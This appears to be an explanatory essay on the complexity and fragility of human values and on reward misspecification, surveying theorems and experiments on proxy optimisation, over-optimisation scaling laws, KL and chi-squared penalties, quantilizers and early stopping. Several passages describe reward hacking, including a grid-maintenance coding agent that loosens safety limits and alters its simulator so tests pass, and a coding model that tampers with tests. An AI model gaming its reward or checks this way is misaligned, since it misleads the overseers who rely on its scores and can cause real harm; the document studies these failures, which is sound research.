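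Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a later article that Yudkowsky edited, separates two claims. Complexity means that an AI system would need a long description of what people value to act on it "without further looking at humans". Fragility means that a small error in that description causes a much larger loss of value. The article gives the example of an exact description that takes 1,000 bytes. A system with only 950 of them may create none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it.

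The case that human values are complex rests partly on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, friendship, freedom and adventure. These do not seem to reduce to one another. The article's second argument is that most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description, so we should expect attempts to reduce values to a simple principle to fail. This argument seems weak to the extent that evolution and culture, unlike a random number generator, produce highly regular things.

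Fragility doesn't follow from complexity. A photograph takes megabytes to store, but it is still recognisable with 5 percent of its pixels missing. A phone number is short, but *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that dialling nine of its ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90 percent similar to your friend. To find out whether values are more like the photograph or the phone number, we need a model of what an optimiser does when its reward leaves out something we value.

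### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores the others. The machine then changes the world step by step, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

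Their Theorem 1 is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention and screens have limited space, the squares of the four values can total at most 100. Revenue and quality are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy is the sum of those two. Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 4 and the other two at 5, so the squares total 82.

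| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Diversity and well-being falling | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Diversity and well-being at zero | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine uses only spare resources, and utility rises to 20, the highest the constraint allows. But the proxy can still rise, so the machine then takes resources from diversity and well-being. Utility drops below its starting level when those two fall below about 2.3 each, and it ends at 14.1. Because the proxy rises throughout, designers who watch only the proxy would not notice that utility had started to fall.

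The harm at the end depends on how the attributes combine. Utility is a sum here, so losing all diversity and well-being leaves the value of the other two attributes intact. If utility were the product of the four numbers, the same path would take it from 400 up to 625 and then down to 0. Yudkowsky's examples are closer to the product, since he thinks discoveries are worth almost nothing if nobody experiences them. So the disagreement about fragility is partly over whether the things people value add up or depend on one another.

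### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising an incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low. The recommender example can't show this, because none of its attributes can fall below zero, so utility can't either. Lowering those floors would not change the result. With a sum of squares, well-being of −3 uses as much of the budget as well-being of 3, so pushing it below zero would leave less for the other attributes. The loss can be unlimited only if the neglected attribute can keep getting worse and keeps freeing resources as it does.

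A smaller example with both features has two attributes, $x$ and $y$, whose total may not exceed zero, and a utility of $2 - e^{-x} - e^{-y}$. Each extra unit of either attribute adds less utility than the one before, and each further unit lost removes more. If the proxy is $x$ alone, the machine lowers $y$ to its minimum and raises $x$ by the same amount.

| Floor of $y$ | Final $x$ | Final utility |
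|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| −5 | 5 | −146 |
| −10 | 10 | −22,024 |

Under the general condition in Theorem 2, full optimisation of any incomplete proxy is guaranteed to end at or below any given level of utility, however low, if the floor of some neglected attribute is low enough for that level. The necessary and sufficient condition is that, for every level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. In other words, a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad.

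Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. It holds if utility and resource costs are both sums over attributes, costs rise at no less than some minimum rate, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Without diminishing returns, an omission can be harmless. For example, someone with two bank accounts might tell a machine to maximise the balance in the first. The machine could move any amount across, overdrawing the second without limit, and the total would stay the same. The set of states with a given total is unbounded, so the condition fails.

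This is a stronger kind of result than Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which shows only that some change of policy is bad. Here, any learning algorithm leads to a bad result if it optimises fully. But the model assumes that less of any one attribute always allows more of any other, whereas real attributes often rise and fall together. For example, a recommender that makes its users miserable may lose them and the ad revenue they bring, so a revenue proxy protects well-being to some extent.

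Arbital's reply is that such links tend to break when a system has more options. A system that values only happiness and can only nudge society might promote freedom, because freer people are often happier. A very powerful one could do better by its own measure with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. This seems right as a warning about extreme capability. Still, the theorem assumes rather than shows that the trade-offs are available, and how low the floors are has to be worked out separately for each thing people value.

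### Proxies that mention everything

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that a proxy can fail even when its designer lists every attribute, because it may still be simpler than what people want. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, took up this suggestion by looking at the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would rate even one of these states as very bad, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and still leads to that state.

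In the recommender, the worst such state has one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, for a utility of 10. A proxy that gives ad revenue a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0.01 ends with a utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from ignoring diversity and well-being altogether. But a proxy with weights of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9 ends at 19.97 out of a possible 20. So the loss here depends on how wrong the trade-offs are, and value is not fragile in the sense that any small mistake ruins it.

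If the proxy's value for every outcome is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, then choosing the outcome with the highest proxy value loses at most $2\varepsilon$, because the proxy can overrate the chosen outcome by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. An omission is therefore catastrophic only if it causes a large error in the proxy's value for an outcome the system can reach.

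Developers can check only a sample of cases. Cross and colleagues consider a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy could be right about the other three settings and still give the crash the highest value. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and one wrong value would still be enough to rank a crash highest. Cross and colleagues also prove that when the possible states form a continuum, a proxy can be almost exactly right in any share of cases short of 100% and still give the worst state the highest value. The proof adds a thin spike to the true values at the worst state.

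Cross and colleagues show that such proxies exist, but they stress that they do not show training is likely to find one. Networks tend to learn simple functions, and the spike is an unnatural one for them to learn. Cross and colleagues would like to know how likely bad proxies are, but they point out that this depends on what counts as simple for a particular training process.

An error in the reward that looks small can matter if the system collects it often enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system whose proxy gives a small reward for reaching something that is useful only as a means to the real goal. Suppose the real goal is worth 1,000, but the system can reach it only once every 1,000 steps, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 50 for each step spent at the means, the system will stay there and never reach the goal. The error is only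 5 percent of the reward for the goal, but it is 50 times the best average reward per step from pursuing the goal.

### A definition of catastrophe

All of these results start from an error in the proxy and describe the damage it does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead examines how much designers must tell a system to keep the damage within limits. It studies consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about. With such an objective, a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the objective also permits any method.

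In their model, an outcome is the full sequence of the system's future observations, and each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designers choose a proxy in advance. The system then learns how its environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average performance a policy can achieve when chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The primordial value is what a fully capable system achieves when it optimises a reward function chosen with no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something disordered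 and worthless, so the primordial value is much lower than the contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the contemporary value and a point slightly above the primordial value.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

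The definition is loose in one respect, because nothing stops the threshold from being as high as the contemporary value, in which case even a slight loss counts as a catastrophe. In their November 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues replaced it with a definition that has degrees. The upper baseline, $V^{\emptyset}$, is what happens if nobody deploys the system. The lower one, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

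$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}).$$

In a small example where the baselines are 7.8 and 0, a half-catastrophic result is 3.9 or less. A robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse than if nobody had switched it on, but the result is only very slightly catastrophic.

### How many bits a safe reward needs

The theorem in the earlier paper uses the threshold, written $V^{\dagger}$. If the system's average performance is at least $V^{\dagger}$, then, under assumptions examined below,

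$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^{\dagger}\log_2\frac{V^{\dagger}}{q} + (1-V^{\dagger})\log_2\frac{1-V^{\dagger}}{1-q}\right].$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward $r^*$ and the proxy $\hat r$, the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. A message of fixed length from the designers must contain at least that many bits. On the right, $q$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation around it. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is $p$. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability $V^{\dagger}$ and one that lands heads with probability $q$.

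Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe and one in a million is attainable. Suppose also that the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The system will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest, so the designers need a proxy whose top-ranked outcome in every group is reasonably likely to be safe.

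With a threshold of 0.5 and $q$ of 0.01, raising the chance of safety from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least

$$0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.82 - 0.49 = 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

per group. A million groups need about 2.3 million bits. That is roughly 290 kilobytes, about the plain text of a short novel. If people conveyed it by choosing between pairs of replies, each choice would supply at most one bit, so they would have to make at least 2.3 million choices. This would be expensive, but a large company could afford it.

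For the bound to be prohibitive, attainability must be far lower than one in a million.

| Highest attainability | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |
| 1 in a quintillion ($10^{18}$) | 2.3 quintillion bits | 290 petabytes |

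The other term matters much less. Lowering $q$ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the information needed per group only from 2.3 to 9 bits.

Marklund and colleagues think real cases are far down the table. For their coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and test results. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the designers would need to specify millions or billions of them because any one record is so unlikely to be attainable.

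The second part of this is plausible, but the estimate of terabytes looks too high. The formula counts the bits needed to identify some safe record, not to write it out in full. If one record in a billion is safe, about 30 bits are enough to identify a safe one in an agreed list, however long the records are. It would take terabytes only if safe records were so rare that their share of the total began with trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

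### Whether human values have enough structure to escape the bound

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future of the grid is safe gives no information about another future that differs only by a single line in a log. People's values don't work this way, and neither do reward models, which are useful because they generalise.

Marklund and colleagues address this in a second theorem. They divide outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards in different cells. The bound has the same form, but $p$ is now the highest attainability of any cell, meaning the chance that the system can reach some outcome in it. Every policy ends in some cell, so if there are $N$ cells, at least one has an attainability of $1/N$ or more, and the multiplier $1/p$ can't exceed $N$. If human values distinguished only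 a thousand kinds of outcome, the bound in the worked example would be at most 2,330 bits.

They reply that generalisation probably won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. In the extreme case, where the environment is predictable and the outcomes in a cell are all attainable or all unattainable, reaching the cell is exactly as hard as reaching any one outcome in it, so the multiplier stays in the millions or billions. But this result depends heavily on the outcomes being attainable together. For example, a cell might contain 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable or all unattainable, the chance that the cell is attainable is also one in a million. If they are independent, it is about one in a thousand, and the bound is a thousand times lower. A broad category such as "the grid runs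 for a year without a major blackout" contains an enormous number of records, and a capable system could almost certainly reach one of them.

Asking how many independent categories there are amounts to asking how complex human values are. A proxy can't carry more information about the true reward than the true reward contains. If an exact description of human values took 1,000 bytes, as in Arbital's illustration, no proxy would need more than about 8,000 bits. A proxy could need millions of bits only if human values contained at least that many. The theorem therefore can't be used as evidence that human values are complex, because it assumes they are and derives the consequences.

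It also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. The November paper by Marklund and colleagues gives good reasons to doubt this. People have long changed the world to suit themselves, and still do. They also evolved to want what was already there, such as the oxygen in the air. A system that knows how the world works therefore has evidence about what people want, even if nobody tells it.

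Likewise, in the simple case with safe and unsafe outcomes, a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. Anyone who knows where each policy leads could use this to guess which outcomes are safe. The system in the model never does this, because it only maximises the proxy it already has.

### Whether human text supplies the missing bits

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of mostly human writing. In Marklund and colleagues' model, everything that designers pass on about the true reward counts as part of their message, including this text. The bound therefore still applies with pretraining, but pretraining might satisfy it. A corpus of 10 terabytes contains 80 trillion bits. If only one bit in a million gave new information about what people value, that would still be 80 million bits, about 34 times what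 the worked example requires.

The reward model also has to be able to store the information. A model with 10 billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 160 billion bits. By the same calculation, that is enough only if the highest attainability is at least about one in 70 billion.

Training the proxy on text may also lower the requirement. The theorem assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals, so the designers have to cover all million groups equally. But people write mostly about things that happen or could happen, and a proxy trained on their writing would be most accurate about those. This helps less with outcomes that only a far more capable system could bring about, since people have written little about them and may never have imagined most.

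The information must also be in the reward that the system optimises. A language model may have read thousands of pages about boredom while its reward contains no penalty for repetition. Similarly, Arbital points out that learning from labelled examples may leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes ambiguous because no example depends on them.

Designers need to supply much of this information because they must settle the reward in advance. If they could wait until the system knew which of the million groups was attainable, they would need to supply only about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback for this reason, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, updating the proxy along the way can avoid the losses.

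Both models assume a system that optimises its proxy as far as possible. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very few bits can improve on the contemporary value if the system optimises it only gently.

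## Does limiting optimisation make an imperfect reward safe?

The worst results described so far assume a system that pushes its proxy reward as high as it can. Developers rarely optimise that far. They stop training early, penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, or pick the highest-scoring of a limited number of replies. These limits help only if the true reward rises before it falls and developers can tell when to stop.

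### How the true reward rises and then falls

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens as systems get better at optimising. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes on these proxies. As the networks grew, the true reward fell with five of the proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

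In one traffic task, the network controlled a car that had to join a highway among simulated human drivers. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the on-ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the stopped car's passengers on the ramp.

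Five out of nine may be an undercount, because one of the Atari proxies that Pan and colleagues list as harmless also lowered the true reward when they trained for longer. But what counts as a failure depends on which reward they called true. In the insulin task, the true reward was based on the patient's expected costs, so a network that kept patients healthier at greater expense counted as hacking.

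Pan and colleagues checked the correlation between the proxy and true rewards in four environments. In three of them, the two were positively correlated, and the correlation weakened during training but remained high. So a proxy can agree well with the true reward on a system's current behaviour and still be unsafe to optimise further.

Measuring the same effect in language models would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true reward and used them to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels and optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

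They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the base policy is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 replies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

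Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ in the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, which means taking the best of about 1,400 replies. It returns to its starting value at $d = 5$, which means taking the best of about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

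Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

One example from Gao and colleagues is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten replies was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is plainly an imperfect judge itself, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not account for any gap between the gold labels and what people really want.

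Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A high proxy score then tends to overstate the true score, but each extra proxy point still raises the true score by half a point on average. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

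They also tested the KL penalty that developers commonly use in RLHF. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given distance from the base policy. In their setup, the penalty worked like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Developers can also collect new judgements and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that $k$ rounds of this add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if the same curve applies afresh in each round. Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to 100. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws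 for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, using GPT-4 to judge quality.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one and tested it on newer models. Their theory treats the true rewards of replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL divergence from the base policy and $M$ the number of comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

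$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given reply is relevant to a prompt. The first limit comes from a standard inequality for KL divergence, by which the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Choosing the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, and even the best of that many draws is only so good. Moving the model much further than $K \approx \log(pM)$ therefore brings no benefit that the data can support, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

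Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This fit explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels were exact, and about 95 to 96 percent when random noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well. Either way the growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent.

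These experiments select or reweight replies from a fixed model, so they don't show what happens when reinforcement learning produces new kinds of reply. But they suggest that, with better reward models, optimisation still stops helping beyond some point.

### A guarantee relative to a base policy

Developers can use these curves to estimate roughly where a peak lies if they can measure the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) looked for a guarantee that doesn't require measuring the true reward during training. They start from a base policy, such as a language model before reward optimisation or a typical human driver. They call a reward function a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define hacking as doing worse than the base policy on the true reward.

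To derive the guarantee, scale visit counts to add up to 1, so that they form a probability distribution. Call it $\mu_0$ for the base policy and $\mu$ for the new one. Then express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, writing $z$ for the true reward and $\tilde z$ for the proxy. The proxy splits into a part that follows the true reward and a part that doesn't:

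$$\tilde z = r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\; e$$

Under the base policy, the error $e$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with $z$. Now average both sides over the new policy. If $\tilde g$ is its gain in proxy reward and $g$ its gain in true reward, then

$$\tilde g = r g + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[e].$$

The danger is that the last term is large, meaning that the new policy has found places where the proxy is too generous. But since the error averages 0 under the base policy, the new policy can raise it only by making some states and actions more likely and others less so. The chi-squared divergence measures the size of that shift:

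$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}-1\right)^2\right]$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the square root is 0.6. Any policy that raises the proxy reward by more than 0.6 standard deviations therefore beats the base policy on the true reward, and a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25.

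A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from some top share of a base model's replies to a prompt. The table shows how quickly the guarantee disappears, assuming that proxy scores follow a normal distribution and that $r = 0.8$. The last column shows what the true gain would be in the favourable case where the two rewards are jointly normal.

| Share of replies kept | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
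|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Top 25% | 1.27 | 3 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 9 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee fails before the quantilizer is narrowed to the top tenth of replies. A negative number means only that the correlation and the divergence don't rule out the policy doing harm.

Quantilizers also have a guarantee that holds even if the reward doesn't correlate with human values. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10 percent of the base model's replies makes no reply more than ten times as likely as the base model does, so its expected harm is at most ten times the base model's. This is reassuring only if the base model causes very little harm.

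### What happened when Laidlaw and colleagues tried it

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, as Gao and colleagues had done. The base model's true reward was 16.37. Optimising the proxy with no penalty lowered the true reward to 9.16. With the usual KL penalty it was 16.81, and with a chi-squared penalty 16.94, as medians over five training runs.

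Both penalties prevented hacking, but neither gained much. The difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty (a standard deviation of 0.27), so this is weak evidence that chi-squared is better. The results also use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the true reward.

The experiments make a stronger case for penalising changes in visit counts rather than changes in action probabilities. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but in longer tasks, including those that language models carry out as agents, small changes to each action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same insulin simulator as Pan and colleagues but reversed the rewards, so the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin each time eventually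 took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In this simulator, penalising changes in action probabilities never improved on the base policy, while penalising changes in visit counts reduced the health loss by about a third.

### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

Skalse and colleagues proved that only an exact proxy is unhackable over an open set of policies, even if those policies are all very close to a base policy. This is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, because an unhackable proxy must not misrank any pair of policies, whereas the guarantee only compares each policy with the base policy.

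Both can hold for the cleaning robot whose proxy reward leaves out the kitchen. If the base policy cleans each room independently with probability 0.5, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is about 0.82.

| Probabilities for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy return | True return | Guaranteed true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (base policy) | 1.0 | 1.5 | |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.74 |
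| 0.8, 0.7, 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.73 |

Moving from the second policy to the third raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But both policies beat the base policy, as the theorem guarantees in advance. An owner who only wants the robot to do better than before can accept the third policy's lower true return, but it is still a loss for an owner who wants the best possible robot.

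### Errors that are rare but enormous

*Correlated Proxies* measures distance with the chi-squared divergence, but developers usually use KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this choice can matter a great deal. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and ask how likely very large errors are. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, as with adult heights, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential, as with personal wealth.

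A model can raise its average proxy score by about 1 without improving its replies if, in a fraction $1/t$ of cases, it gives a reply with an error of at least $t$. If such replies have probability $q$ under the base policy, the KL divergence is roughly $\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{tq}$. How this divergence changes as $t$ grows depends on how fast $q$ shrinks. The table compares a light tail, $q = e^{-t}$, with a heavy one, $q = 1/t^3$.

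| Error size $t$ | Share of replies | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.67 | 0.37 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.013 | 1,000 |

With the heavy tail, the model can inflate its score with almost no KL divergence by making rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any target score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model by KL. Such a policy may still be no more useful than the base model. With light tails, a small KL divergence permits only a small rise in the average score. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty enough can raise the true reward to any level.

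As the last column shows, a chi-squared penalty would be large for this trick, because it squares the change in probability when a very rare event is made a thousand or a million times more likely. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues can use the chi-squared divergence to put a lower limit on the true gain. But their theorem applies only if both rewards have finite variance under the base policy, and some heavy-tailed distributions don't.

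Quantilizers can also fail. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that keeps only replies whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually selects for errors alone, and the average true reward falls back to the base model's level.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal and so light-tailed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring input they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence, more than taking the best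 of 60,000 replies, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

This suggests the trick was not a practical danger for those two models. But light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors, and the errors are probably not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find the bad policies, but they recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward as a precaution.

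### When to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true return rises and then falls. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If training starts inside the solid and the proxy and true rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, both returns rise at first. When the path hits a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return. The cleaning robot reaches a face when all its time is in use, because it can then clean the attic more often only by neglecting the kitchen.

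Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. If training moves at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy, the angle between the direction of movement and the true reward could be as much as $\phi + \theta$. The true return is guaranteed to rise only while that sum is below 90 degrees. The developer can stay within this limit by stopping when the increase in proxy return per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible rate. The 0.6 in the earlier example is the value of $\sin\theta$ when $\cos\theta$ is 0.8.

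Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small artificial environments, with proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. Without the rule, the true return fell from its peak in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop training as soon as the return might fall under any reward within the angle, even though further training would still raise the return under most of them.

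Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' law, shows that gentle optimisation can help even when designers convey almost nothing about what they want. The procedure starts with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then shifts the probabilities to maximise $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from the starting distribution. For a small $\lambda$, the true value changes by about $\lambda$ times the covariance between the proxy and true values of those policies. This covariance can be positive even if the proxy carries only a fraction of a bit of information about what the designers want, and then a small enough $\lambda$ increases the true value.

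The theorem requires that some of the starting policies really are better than others. It shows only that a suitable proxy and $\lambda$ exist, not how to find them, and the improvement may be tiny.

### What the limits cost

A system that stays close to its base policy can't do much better than that policy, even with a perfect reward. The inequality that limits the error also limits the true gain to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. How much this matters depends on the task. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and insulin environments, training with the best penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward, compared with about 21 percent in the pandemic environment.

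The tradeoff between safety and capability is worst where people most want a system to surpass them. Suppose a base model trained on human writing would describe a working cure for some disease once in a billion attempts. Making it do so reliably requires a KL divergence from the base model of about 21 and a chi-squared divergence of about a billion. A quantilizer would have to keep only the top billionth of replies, and it could then guarantee only that expected harm is at most a billion times the base model's. A dangerous plan that the base model would produce once in a trillion attempts could appear once in a thousand.

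Staying close to the base policy also doesn't help much if that policy already hacks its reward occasionally. If a coding model tampers with the tests in 1 percent of its attempts, a policy that tampers every time can have a KL divergence from it of only 4.6 nats, the same as taking the best of about 270 replies. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary improvement would also allow the model to tamper every time.

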